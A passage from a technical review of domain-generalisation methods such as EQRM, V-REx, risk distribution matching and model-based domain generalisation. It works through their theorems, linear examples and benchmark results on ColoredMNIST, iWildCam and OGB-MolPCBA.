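At α = 0.9 the two weights are 1.41 and −0.41. At α = 0.983 they are 2 and −1, the same as in MM-REx with a minimum weight of −1. These weights stay the same however close the two risks are, whereas under V-REx both weights approach ½ as the difference between the risks approaches zero.

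### When alpha stops being a probability

The coefficient b on X2 falls slowly as α rises. For b to reach 0.01, Φ⁻¹(α) must be about 139, so 1 − α must be smaller than e⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰. No one could collect enough domains to test a failure rate that small.

The levels used on ColoredMNIST, 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, are so close to 1 that a computer cannot distinguish them from it in ordinary arithmetic. Eastwood and colleagues therefore used the approximation

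Φ⁻¹(α) ≈ √(−2 ln(1 − α)),

which gives multipliers from 14 to 45. In the linear example, these correspond to values of b from 0.08 to 0.03. At the highest level, the weights on the two domains are about 32 and −31. Such weights would help to explain a remark in their appendix that EQRM tends to have much larger losses and gradients than other methods, and often needs a lower learning rate after pretraining with ERM.

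The levels drawn for DomainBed were at most 0.99. At these levels, the multiplier never exceeds 2.33 and b in the linear example never falls below 0.27. EQRM therefore comes close to the causal predictor only at levels far from those where α describes a plausible share of domains, at least with two training domains like these.

### Equal risks and the worst case

Exact QRM at α = 1 minimises the worst-case risk, whereas EQRM approaches equal risks across the training domains as α approaches 1. They give the same predictor when s has no upper bound. If s can only be 1 or 3, exact QRM gives b = 0.4, while EQRM approaches b = 0.

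The difference is larger when the noise in the label changes. Suppose that s = 10 everywhere and that the only two domains have var(NY) = 1 and var(NY) = 3. Equal risks then require b = 1, as explained earlier. The Gaussian version of EQRM gives

b = (2 + 1.414 Φ⁻¹(α))/(12 + 1.414 Φ⁻¹(α)).

| Objective | b | Risk, var(NY) = 1 | Risk, var(NY) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
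| Exact QRM, α = 1 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 2.31 |
| Gaussian EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 2.33 |
| Gaussian EQRM, α = 0.999 | 0.39 | 1.89 | 2.63 |
| Gaussian EQRM, α = 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.87 | 7.54 | 7.57 |
| Equal risks | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Above α = 0.76, raising α increases the risk in both domains, which has no benefit if these are the only domains. It helps only if the noise can grow far beyond its training values. In a new domain with var(NY) = 20, the causal predictor has a risk of 20 and the exact QRM predictor a risk of 12.4, while the equal-risks predictor's risk stays at 10. Using EQRM with a very high α therefore assumes that whatever made the training risks differ will vary much more in future.

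### When equal risks identify the causes

Eastwood and colleagues give conditions under which EQRM recovers the causal predictor. They show that the training risks become equal as α approaches 1, and that among predictors with equal risks, the one with the lowest risk must be the causal one.

The first part compares the EQRM solution with any predictor f₀ that has the same risk μ₀ in every training domain. The standard deviation of f₀'s risks is zero, so its Gaussian objective is μ₀ at every α. The EQRM solution minimises the objective, so it cannot do worse:

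μ̂ + Φ⁻¹(α) σ̂ ≤ μ₀.

Under squared loss, μ̂ is at least zero, so σ̂ ≤ μ₀/Φ⁻¹(α). This bound goes to zero as α approaches 1. A similar argument works for the kernel fit with the default bandwidth. The proof assumes that such an f₀ exists among the available predictors and that there is unlimited data within each domain.

The second part is a theorem with five assumptions:

- The label is a linear function of observed variables plus noise, Y = cᵀX + N.
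- The learner considers all linear predictors.
- The loss is the squared error.
- The causal predictor, with coefficients c, has the same risk in every domain.
- The domains differ enough that no other predictor has equal risks as low as the causal predictor's.

To make the last assumption exact, write δ for the difference between the causal coefficients and the learned ones. The learned predictor's risk in domain e exceeds the causal predictor's by

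δᵀ Eₑ[XXᵀ] δ + 2δᵀ Eₑ[NX].

The assumption says that this excess can be the same in every training domain, and at most zero, only if δ = 0.

The proof is short. The causal predictor has equal risks across domains, so the best predictor with equal risks must do at least as well. Its excess risk over the causal predictor is then the same in every domain and not positive, so δ is zero by the last assumption. The harder part is showing that a given set of domains satisfies that assumption.

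In the linear example, the excess is

(1 − a − b)² var(N1) + b²(2 + s) − 4b.

If two domains differ in s, the excess can be equal in both only if b = 0. The excess is then (1 − a)² var(N1), which is at most zero only if a = 1, so two domains are enough to identify the cause. If the domains differ only in var(N1), the excess is equal in both only if a = 1 − b, and it is then at most zero for every b between 0 and 4/(2 + s). The assumption fails in this case, and equal risks do not identify the cause.

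For larger models, Eastwood and colleagues show that the domains need to intervene only on the effects of Y. For each effect, it is enough for one domain to fix the variable at a non-zero value or shift it by a constant relative to a common baseline. The remaining variables only need to vary enough that they are not exact linear combinations of one another. The corresponding theorem for V-REx requires three separate interventions on every variable. The weaker requirement helps someone with a table of measured variables, but Eastwood and colleagues' theorem does not cover a network that has to extract its variables from image pixels.

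### When the causal predictor's risk varies

The assumption of constant causal risk fails whenever var(NY) changes between domains, as in the table above. In simulations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, V-REx estimated the causal weights well when the noise in the effects varied across domains, but poorly when the noise in the label varied. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, which IRM avoids.

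Pure covariate shift can also violate the assumption if some inputs are harder than others. Small tumours are harder to recognise than large ones, so a predictor that uses only the right features will have a higher risk in a hospital with more small tumours. If NY in the linear example is replaced by X1 times an independent noise term with variance 2, the causal predictor's risk becomes 2 var(N1). This is 2 in a domain with var(N1) = 1 and 8 in one with var(N1) = 4, although the rule that links X1 to Y is the same in both. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) addresses domain generalisation when the distribution of the stable features shifts in this way.

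EQRM cannot distinguish such differences in difficulty from differences caused by a spurious feature, because it uses only one number per domain, the risk. When α is moderate, it therefore puts more weight on the hard domains, which may be reasonable. When α is extreme, it lowers accuracy in the easy domains to make the risks equal.

### Tests on simulated data and coloured digits

Eastwood and colleagues first tested EQRM on the linear example, with 1,000 training domains and 200,000 samples per domain. The predictor trained at each α had the lowest risk at the matching quantile. As α approached 1, the coefficients moved towards a = 1 and b = 0, and the risk distribution narrowed to a spike at the causal predictor's risk. With fewer domains, the estimates of the 90% quantile became less accurate.

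This confirms that the algorithm does what the theory predicts under ideal conditions, with many independent domains and a constant risk for the causal predictor. ColoredMNIST, with two training domains, meets only the constant-risk condition, since its labels have the same 25% noise in every domain.

The ColoredMNIST experiments used a small network with two hidden layers, trained either from random initial weights or after the ERM warm-up described earlier. Each method had five candidate settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over ten runs.

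| Method | Random initial weights | After ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 ± 1.5% | 27.9 ± 1.5% |
| GroupDRO | 27.3 ± 0.9% | 29.0 ± 1.1% |
| IRM | 52.5 ± 2.4% | 69.7 ± 0.9% |
| V-REx | 55.2 ± 4.0% | 71.6 ± 0.5% |
| EQRM | 53.4 ± 1.7% | 71.4 ± 0.4% |

ERM trained on greyscale digits, which have no colour to exploit, reached 72.1 ± 0.7%. After pretraining, EQRM came within a percentage point of this. It did no better than V-REx, as expected, because with two domains both methods trade the average risk against the gap between the two risks. If one method settles at a point where a gap remains, the other would settle there too with a suitable penalty weight, and the experiment chose that weight by test accuracy. The test therefore shows that EQRM can act as an equal-risks penalty, but gives little evidence about the value of estimating a quantile.

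The two-bit version of ColoredMNIST shows why such a penalty stops the predictor from using colour. Let the predictor output p times the shape when colour and shape agree, and q times the shape when they disagree. If shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, equal risks under squared loss require either p = q, which ignores colour, or p + q = 4. The lowest risk is 0.75 when p = q and 3 when p + q = 4, so the best predictor with equal risks uses only the shape. The same is true at 10% label noise. At that noise level, the colour-dependent predictor that passes IRMv1's test has training risks of 0.24 and 0.30, so a strong enough penalty on their difference rules it out.

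GroupDRO's poor result shows that focusing on the harder training domain is not enough. Singh and colleagues concluded that the superquantile is not enough either, since colour predicts the label in the same direction in every mixture of the two training domains. Their model performed poorly on the reversed test domain even at the most cautious setting. When they added the variance of the risks to the objective, its accuracy came closer to that of the greyscale network, which shows that the spread of the risks matters more than their tail on this dataset.

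### Matching whole distributions of losses

EQRM and V-REx reduce each domain to its average loss. In *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023) instead compare the losses of individual examples. They call the distribution of these losses within one domain its "risk distribution", which differs from the distribution QRM uses, that of the domains' average losses.

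Two domains can have the same risk but different distributions of losses. If every image in one domain has a loss of 0.5, while half the images in another have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, V-REx and EQRM see no difference. Risk distribution matching penalises it. The objective is

average risk + (λ/m) Σ MMD²(Tₑ, T),

where Tₑ is the distribution of losses in domain e and T is the distribution over all domains together. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are:

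MMD²(Tₑ, T) = E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(r, u)] + E[k(u, u′)].

Here r and r′ are losses drawn from domain e, and u and u′ are losses drawn from the pool. The similarity k is 1 for equal losses and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows. With the Gaussian-shaped k that Nguyen and colleagues use, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Computing this for every domain takes a lot of computation, so their final method compares the pool only with the domain that has the highest average loss. They argue that this domain usually has the most unusual distribution, and they found that the full and shortened penalties differed only slightly during training. On DomainNet, a collection of 586,575 images in six styles, the shortened penalty cut training time from 9,854 to 7,749 seconds and raised accuracy from 43.1% to 43.4%.

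On ColoredMNIST, the method of Nguyen and colleagues reached 56.3 ± 1.5% from random initial weights and 72.4 ± 1.0% after ERM pretraining. The differences between methods are too small to support their conclusions that matching whole distributions produces stronger invariance than matching averages and that their method exceeds the greyscale network. After pretraining, it is 0.8 percentage points ahead of V-REx and 0.3 ahead of the greyscale network, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across its own runs. The figures for the other methods come from the paper by Eastwood and colleagues.

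Across five DomainBed datasets, the method averaged 64.8% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for EQRM and 64.6% for CORAL. The EQRM and CORAL figures also come from earlier papers. Estimating a distribution of losses requires larger batches, and accuracy rose with batch size in a separate test on PACS. Some of the advantage over EQRM may therefore come from the larger batches rather than the matching.

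In the linear example with Gaussian noise, matching the loss distributions across domains accepts the same predictors as matching the risks. The prediction error is Gaussian with mean zero, so its variance, which is the risk, determines the whole distribution of losses. If the label noise changes between domains, matching the distributions, like matching the risks, selects the effect X2 over the cause X1.

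## Whether the quantile promise holds on new domains

EQRM fits a smooth distribution to a predictor's risks on the training domains and minimises a quantile of that distribution. If the estimated 90% quantile is 0.5, the risk should be at most 0.5 in about nine out of ten new domains. This holds only if each training domain has enough data to estimate its risk precisely, there are enough training domains, and the new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains.

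### The convergence bound

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of domains m and the number of samples per domain n grow. Let q(α) be the true α-quantile of a predictor's risk and q̂(α) the estimate. With high probability,

q(α − ε₂) ≤ q̂(α) + ε₁

for every predictor in the class at once. If α = 0.9, ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 guarantees a risk of at most 0.55 in 80% of new domains.

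The simplified theorem in the main text puts an absolute value around the difference between the two quantiles, which would also rule out estimates that are far too high. The full theorem in the appendix claims only the inequality above, which is the one a user needs. (The printed proof bounds the difference between the true and estimated distributions in the wrong direction, but its steps also work with the sign reversed.)

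The term ε₁ accounts for errors within domains and shrinks as n grows. A training risk is an average over n samples, so it can be too low by chance. For a fixed classifier that scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the largest possible standard error of this average is 0.25 with four samples and about 0.02 with 630. Because ε₁ must cover all predictors and all training domains, it is larger than these figures suggest.

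The term ε₂ covers errors across domains. One part of it is random and shrinks as m grows. For the kernel estimate, the chance that this part exceeds ε is at most

8K exp(−mε²/64),

where K is the number of distributions needed to approximate every estimated risk distribution that the class can produce. Even with K = 1, getting this chance below 5% for ε = 0.1 takes about 32,500 domains. With fewer than 325 domains, the formula gives no ε below 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. The constants are loose, so the theorem is better evidence that the estimate converges than of how fast it does. Eastwood and colleagues say that with few domains α still controls how cautious the predictor is, but "with a less precise interpretation".

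The other part of ε₂ is bias, which is the error described earlier from assuming the wrong distribution shape. In the linear example with ln s standard normal, a Gaussian fitted to unlimited domains underestimates the 99% quantile, so s exceeds the estimate in 2.9% of domains rather than the promised 1%.

The bias of a kernel estimate disappears if its bandwidth shrinks as domains are added. Eastwood and colleagues derive a guarantee for this case, but it requires a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks. It also uses a bandwidth that depends only on the number of domains and the range of the loss. Their experiments on real data instead used a bandwidth proportional to the spread of the training risks. As explained earlier, this proportionality makes the risks equal as α approaches 1. The guarantee and the recovery of the causal predictor therefore apply to different versions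 of the kernel estimate.

### How many domains a quantile needs

The requirements are milder for a single predictor fixed before anyone looks at the domains. Its risk in a random domain is below its 90% quantile with probability 0.9, so all m observed risks are below it with probability 0.9ᵐ. The largest observed risk exceeds the 90% quantile with 95% confidence only if m is at least 29, or at least 299 for the 99% quantile. With three hospitals, the chance that at least one is from the hardest tenth is 27%.

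The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which the proof of the bound also uses, covers all quantiles at once. With 95% confidence, the observed share of domains below any threshold differs from the true share by at most √(ln 40 / (2m)). The table lists this limit as the error in α.

| Domains | Chance that the largest risk exceeds the 90% quantile | Same, 99% quantile | Error in α |
|---|---|---|---|
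| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.14 |
| 243 | over 99.9% | 91% | 0.087 |

The last row is for the training cameras in the WILDS wildlife data. If a fixed predictor's risk stays below some threshold at 90% of these cameras, the true share lies between 81% and 99%. This range is useful, but too wide to distinguish a 95% guarantee from a 99% one.

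EQRM instead selects its predictor for low training risks, which may not carry over to new domains. For example, a network might recognise the background of each training camera and remember which species live there. Its risk on new pictures from those cameras would be low, making ε₁ small, but this method would fail at a new camera. A network can represent far more than a million functions, but even if a learner chose among only a million fixed predictors, the inequality would give an error in α of 0.19 with 243 domains, more than twice the figure for one predictor.

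Setting some domains aside avoids this problem. If the learner trains without 29 randomly chosen hospitals, the largest risk among them is an upper bound on the 90% quantile with 95% confidence. This holds however complex the network is and whatever the shape of the risk distribution, provided each hospital supplies enough data to measure its risk. But also using these hospitals to choose α or the learning rate invalidates the guarantee.

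### Whether domains are independent draws

These counts all assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a researcher recruits ten hospitals from each of ten chains, and the hospitals within a chain share scanners and staining methods. The 100 hospitals may provide little more information than ten independent ones. This would lower the chance that at least one comes from the hardest tenth from almost 100% to about 65%.

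Eastwood and colleagues propose picking 100 US hospitals at random. If the researcher draws from a complete list, the draws would be practically independent even if many hospitals resemble one another. Random sampling has an advantage over assumptions about the type of shift because a researcher can arrange it, but cannot make the label depend on the image in the same way everywhere.

Eastwood and colleagues expect the resulting system to succeed at US hospitals with probability of about α. With a sample of 100 hospitals, that probability could be off by 0.14 even for a predictor fixed in advance, and there is a 37% chance that the sample misses the hardest 1% of hospitals entirely. Hospitals may also refuse to take part, and those that agree may have better equipment or records than the rest. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the process may be expensive, slow and vulnerable to new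 hospitals. They suggest that future work could relax the assumption by using known dependencies between domains, such as when each one supplied its data.

Earlier guarantees that drew domains at random concerned average performance. Eastwood and colleagues place Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2011 paper in this group, along with a 2021 paper by Garg, Kalai, Ligett and Wu. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* studies the more demanding goal of finding a predictor with reasonably low error in every domain of a family, including those not sampled. It proves that the number of random domains required depends on the "domain shattering dimension", a combinatorial measure it introduces. It also relates this measure to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Any class learnable from a single distribution is therefore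 also learnable in this setting, but a large network, whose VC dimension is high, can still require a great many domains.

### A claimed guarantee for small samples

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, answers yes, provided that training includes a strong enough penalty on the size of the predictor. The argument is purely theoretical. It calls a predictor β-stable if replacing one of the E training domains changes its average training loss by at most β. Its central inequality states that, with probability 1 − δ, this average differs from its expected value by at most

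β √(ln(1/δ) / (2EN)),

where N is the number of samples per domain.

This inequality fails in a simple case. Suppose there are 100 domains and each loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing a domain changes the average loss by at most 0.01, so β = 0.01. According to the inequality, the average exceeds its expected value by more than 0.012/√(EN) at most 5% of the time. But the standard error of the average is 0.5/√(EN), about 40 times as large, so with many samples the average exceeds that threshold about 49% of the time. The proof goes wrong by multiplying the deviation by EN without multiplying β by the same factor.

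Correcting this would leave another problem, which Zheng acknowledges. The bound on the test risk also includes a term for the distance between training and test domains, which training cannot reduce. This term is 2.83M times the average Jensen–Shannon distance, where M is the highest possible loss. The distance measures how easily two distributions can be told apart, and it reaches 0.83 when they do not overlap. The bound is then useless because it exceeds twice the highest possible loss. Real hospitals can come close to this case. In the pneumonia study described earlier, a network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the chest X-rays from two hospitals.

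A stronger penalty tightens Zheng's bound on the gap between training and test risk, but it also pushes the predictor towards a constant output, which raises the training risk. The bound is on the mean risk over test domains, so even a corrected version would not reduce the number of domains needed for a quantile.

### Risk quantiles at new cameras

Eastwood and colleagues tested whether the quantile promise holds on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the mean and quantiles of risk over the test cameras.

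| Method | Mean | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 0.68 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 6.95 | 7.46 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.46 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
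| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

At α = 0.9, EQRM's mean risk is a quarter lower than ERM's, and its 90% quantile risk is a third lower. GroupDRO, which minimises the highest training risk, has a higher maximum risk than ERM on the test cameras.

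Eastwood and colleagues conclude that EQRM tends to minimise the quantile it was trained for. The table supports this only at the 90% and 99% quantiles, where the matching α gives the lowest risk. α = 0.75 is best at the 25% quantile, and α = 0.9 is best at the median and the 75% quantile. Training at α = 0.25 gives a higher risk than ERM at the 25% quantile and more than three times ERM's risk at the median.

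One likely reason is how training estimated the quantile. Each batch contained 32 images from eight cameras, so EQRM fitted its distribution to eight risks, each averaged over about four images. In 43% of batches, none of the eight cameras is from the hardest tenth. With so few images per camera, much of the spread in the eight risks also comes from which images were sampled. A quantile of these noisy averages can differ considerably from the same quantile of the cameras' true risks.

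The lower mean also needs explaining. ERM minimises average loss, so a method that gives up average performance for a better tail should have a higher mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be unrepresentative, or may come from a different distribution than the training cameras, because WILDS test domains tend to be harder. The training procedure may also explain the result. Every EQRM model started from a fully trained ERM network and trained further, with a learning rate chosen from seven values. The table has no row for an ERM network that continued training in the same way, so we can't separate the effect of the quantile objective from that of the extra training.

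The differences in the right-hand columns depend on very few cameras. With 48 test cameras, the highest risk comes from one camera and the 99% quantile from the worst two. Only about five cameras lie above the 90% quantile. The results have no error bars, so they do not show how much retraining the networks with different random seeds would change these figures.

Lower risk also did not always mean more correct predictions. Average accuracy at new cameras was 71.5% for ERM, 73.3% for EQRM at α = 0.9 and 71.3% for EQRM at α = 0.99, even though the last model's mean risk was a quarter lower than ERM's. This can happen because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network can lower its risk by becoming less confident, without recognising any more animals. The lower risk is still useful if users rely on the stated probabilities.

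Eastwood and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points between familiar and new cameras for ERM, and by 2.38 on average for EQRM. The EQRM average includes the model trained at α = 0.25, which reached only 58.3% at new cameras but was still 4 points more accurate there than at familiar ones. Without this failed model, the average drop is 3.98 points.

### Risk quantiles for molecules

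The task in OGB-MolPCBA, another WILDS dataset, is to classify molecules from their structure. It has 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains, so by the inequality above, the error in α for a fixed predictor would be only 0.006. But it averages just 3.6 molecules per domain, compared with about 630 images per camera in iWildCam.

The table compares only ERM and EQRM. The preprint also lists IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, but their quantiles are inconsistent with their means. IRM's mean, for example, is below its minimum.

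| Method | Mean | 50% | 90% | 99% | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 12.15 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

Eastwood and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the highest risk falls by more than half at α = 0.99. The highest risk is the risk in just one of 43,793 domains. The 99% quantile, which has over 400 domains above it, falls by only 6%.

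With so few molecules per domain, a domain can have a high measured risk by chance, even if it is no harder than the others. Suppose that every domain is equally hard, and that each molecule has a loss of 5 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The true risk is 0.05 in every domain, so every true quantile is also 0.05. But with four molecules per domain, about 4% of domains contain at least one molecule with a loss of 5 and so have a measured risk of at least 1.25. The measured 99% quantile is therefore 1.25, which is 25 times the true one. ε₁ represents this error, and adding more domains of the same size does not reduce it.

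The size of the highest risk suggests that overconfidence plays a part. If it comes from a single prediction under cross-entropy, a loss of 16.04 means the network gave the correct answer a probability of about one in ten million. A loss of 7.16 corresponds to about one in 1,300, a less extreme error. Average precision, the benchmark's standard metric, was 27.3 for ERM and between 27.1 and 27.4 for the EQRM models.

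### Whether averages hid real progress

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2020 that earlier domain generalisation methods improved little on ERM in average accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues reply that the progress of these methods "was likely never 'lost'" but did not show in averages. They are right that an average can hide high risk on a few domains. On the molecules, the domain with a risk of 16.04 adds less than 0.0004 to ERM's mean risk.

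But their results for the earlier methods do not support the broader claim. On iWildCam, CORAL's 90% quantile is 2.66, compared with 2.73 for ERM. IRM does better than ERM at the 75% and 90% quantiles but has a much higher maximum, and GroupDRO is worse at both the 90% quantile and the maximum. EQRM's improvement over ERM on this dataset also appeared in the averages, with better mean risk and average accuracy at α = 0.9. The comparisons by Singh and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues measure accuracy on other datasets, so they do not test these quantile results.

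The claim is also hard to check on DomainBed. Eastwood and colleagues evaluated EQRM on five of its datasets, each with four or six domains, and say that tail performance cannot be compared meaningfully on them. Having so few domains may also explain why the earlier methods gained so little. Zheng cites a 2024 lower bound by Wang, Wu and Zhang, who attribute the disappointing results to a lack of training domains, though the bound assumes unlimited data within each domain.

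Measuring the risk distribution is still worthwhile, and Eastwood and colleagues point out that it can be done for any predictor, however it was trained. A hospital group choosing between two classifiers could test both at the same 50 hospitals and see where each one fails. Even the classifier with the lower 90% quantile will have a risk above that level at about five hospitals, and the group can examine each of them to see whether the cause is an old scanner, an unusual mix of patients or a few mislabelled slides.

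## Model-based training: constraining predictions by how domains differ

Quantiles of risk measure how badly a predictor does in difficult domains, but minimising them requires no knowledge of what makes those domains difficult. When such knowledge is available, model-based methods encode it in the function G mentioned earlier, which changes the domain of an input, for instance by restaining a tissue slide.

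### Training on difficult versions of an image

The idea grew out of adversarial training, which protects a classifier against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. For each image x with label y, training looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, within a size limit ε, and then adjusts the network to classify the changed image correctly:

minimise over f: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

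Snow or dusk alters an image far more than such a limit allows. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore replaced x + δ with G(x, δ):

minimise over f: E[ max over δ of loss(f(G(x, δ)), y) ].

Here δ describes a condition, such as the amount of snow, and G(x, δ) is the image x as it would look in that condition. Sometimes G is known exactly. For rotated digits, δ is an angle and G turns the image by that angle, so the search is over one number instead of every pixel. Nobody has a formula for adding snow to a photograph, so one has to learn G from pictures.

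The inner maximum is hard to compute for a neural network, so the 2020 paper proposes three approximations. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws k random conditions and trains on the one with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes k gradient ascent steps on δ to increase the loss, then trains on the result. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) trains on all k random versions of the image.

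MRT's objective takes the maximum loss separately for each image, but its pseudocode compares the total loss of a batch under each draw. If losses vary independently across images and follow a normal distribution, a single image's loss under the hardest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the average loss of 100 images, the hardest draw is only 0.15 of these standard deviations above the mean, so MRT would train on conditions only slightly harder than random ones.

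### Two assumptions about how domains arise

In 2021, Robey and colleagues adapted this approach to domain generalisation as Model-Based Domain Generalization (MBDG). They posit one underlying distribution of inputs and labels (X, Y), which nobody observes directly. Their first assumption is that the inputs in every domain e have the same distribution as G(X, e). For rotated digits, X is the upright digit and e is the rotation angle. For tissue slides, X stands for the tissue and G(X, e) for its image at hospital e.

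This excludes very little, because for continuous data some function can turn any distribution into any other. The second assumption is much more restrictive. The label must depend on the underlying input in the same way in every domain:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = G(x, e)).

Restaining a slide satisfies this condition.

### From the worst case to a constraint

The starting point is the worst-case problem described earlier, which minimises the highest risk over all possible domains. The two assumptions turn it into a problem without a maximum in three steps:

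1. Pull every domain back to the underlying distribution. The risk in domain e becomes E[loss(f(G(X, e)), Y)], where only G depends on e.
2. Consider only predictors that satisfy f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e and almost every x. Robey and colleagues call this property G-invariance.
3. Replace f(G(X, e)) with f(X) in the risk. The domain disappears from the expression, so there is nothing left to maximise over.

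This leaves

minimise over f: E[loss(f(X), Y)], subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e.

For rotated digits, the predictor has to classify upright digits well and give the same answer at every angle.

Because of the second step, the result is equivalent to the worst-case problem only among G-invariant predictors. If a single rule links the observed image to the label in all domains, the second assumption implies that this rule gives the same output for x and G(x, e). The best predictor is then G-invariant, so the restriction does not exclude it.

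Full rotations of digits show that the second assumption can hold without such a rule. In a typeface where 9 is an upside-down 6, turning the page doesn't change which digit someone printed, so the assumption holds. But the same picture is a 6 in one domain and a 9 in another, and every G-invariant predictor must treat the two digits alike. No other predictor does better in the worst case, because the picture is ambiguous. If the domains include only rotations of up to 75 degrees, the conflict disappears.

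### G-invariance in the linear example

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and only s, the variance of the noise in the effect X2, changes between domains. The difference X2 − X1 has variance 2 + s. To turn inputs from a domain with s = 1 into inputs from one with s = 3, G can leave X1 unchanged and multiply X2 − X1 by √(5/3), about 1.29. The transformed inputs have exactly the same distribution as inputs from the second domain, so the first assumption holds.

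The prediction X1 + b(X2 − X1) survives this change only if b = 0. Among linear predictors, G-invariance therefore leads to the causal predictor. (A non-linear predictor could still use the sign of X2 − X1, which G preserves.)

But the second assumption fails here. If X2 − X1 is 3 in the first domain, the best guess at NY is 2. G changes the difference to 3.87, and the best guess in the second domain is then 1.55. The theory therefore gives no reason to require invariance in this case, although the result protects against large values of s.

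If only var(N1) changes, say from 1 to 4, G doubles X1 and leaves X2 − X1 unchanged. Requiring G-invariance then discards the cause X1, as matching feature distributions did earlier. This change is a pure covariate shift, but it also violates the second assumption, since doubling X1 should change the prediction of Y.

The theory therefore covers only covariate shifts caused by changes that do not affect the label. If the label is the stage of the cancer, for example, it would not cover a shift to hospitals whose patients have more advanced tumours. A G that matched their images would enlarge the tumours, which would change the correct label.

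### From exact invariance to a trainable objective

Training cannot make a neural network satisfy an exact equality for every image and domain. Robey and colleagues therefore allow a small average divergence:

Dᵉ(f) = E[d(f(X), f(G(X, e)))] ≤ γ for every domain e.

In their experiments, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two predictions assign the same probability to every class. The default margin γ is 0.025. With two classes, an average divergence of 0.025 could mean that every prediction moves from 50% to 61%, or that about one image in 180 flips from 99% to 1% while the rest stay the same. By Pinsker's inequality, keeping the average divergence within this margin limits the average change in the probability of the correct class to about 11 percentage points.

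The next step replaces the constraints with multipliers, one number λ(e) ≥ 0 per domain. Writing R(f) for the risk on the underlying distribution, the dual problem is

maximise over λ, minimise over f: R(f) + Σ λ(e)(Dᵉ(f) − γ).

If f violates the constraint in some domain, raising that domain's λ increases the objective and so penalises the violation more heavily. If f satisfies the constraint with slack, the best λ is zero. To make the problem computable, a neural network replaces the arbitrary function f, averages over N examples replace expectations, and the training domains replace the set of all domains.

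### What the duality theorem bounds

Let P* be the lowest risk of any exactly G-invariant predictor and D̂ the value of the computable dual problem. The main theorem states that, with high probability,

|P* − D̂| ≤ Lγ + kε(1 + ‖λ*‖) + O(√(log N / N)).

The first term comes from the margin γ. L measures how quickly the lowest achievable risk falls as γ grows. If the exactly constrained problem and its dual have the same value, L equals the sum of that problem's optimal multipliers, so it is large when invariance conflicts strongly with low risk.

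The second term comes from using a network, which can approximate any permitted function only to within an average error of ε. The main text calls k a small universal constant, but in the appendix it is the larger of two rates, at which the loss and the divergence can change with the prediction. λ* contains the best multipliers for a slightly tighter margin, γ − kε. (The appendix restates the theorem with a different second term, but its proof arrives at the one given here.)

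The third term is sampling error. It becomes about eight times smaller when N, the number of examples from the underlying distribution, increases from 10,000 to a million.

P* requires invariance in every domain, but D̂ checks it only in the training domains, and there is no term for domains missing from training. No assumption in the appendix covers this gap. The closest one requires that some predictor keep its divergence safely below the margin in all domains. This is plausible, because a predictor with constant output has zero divergence, but it guarantees nothing about the predictor that training finds.

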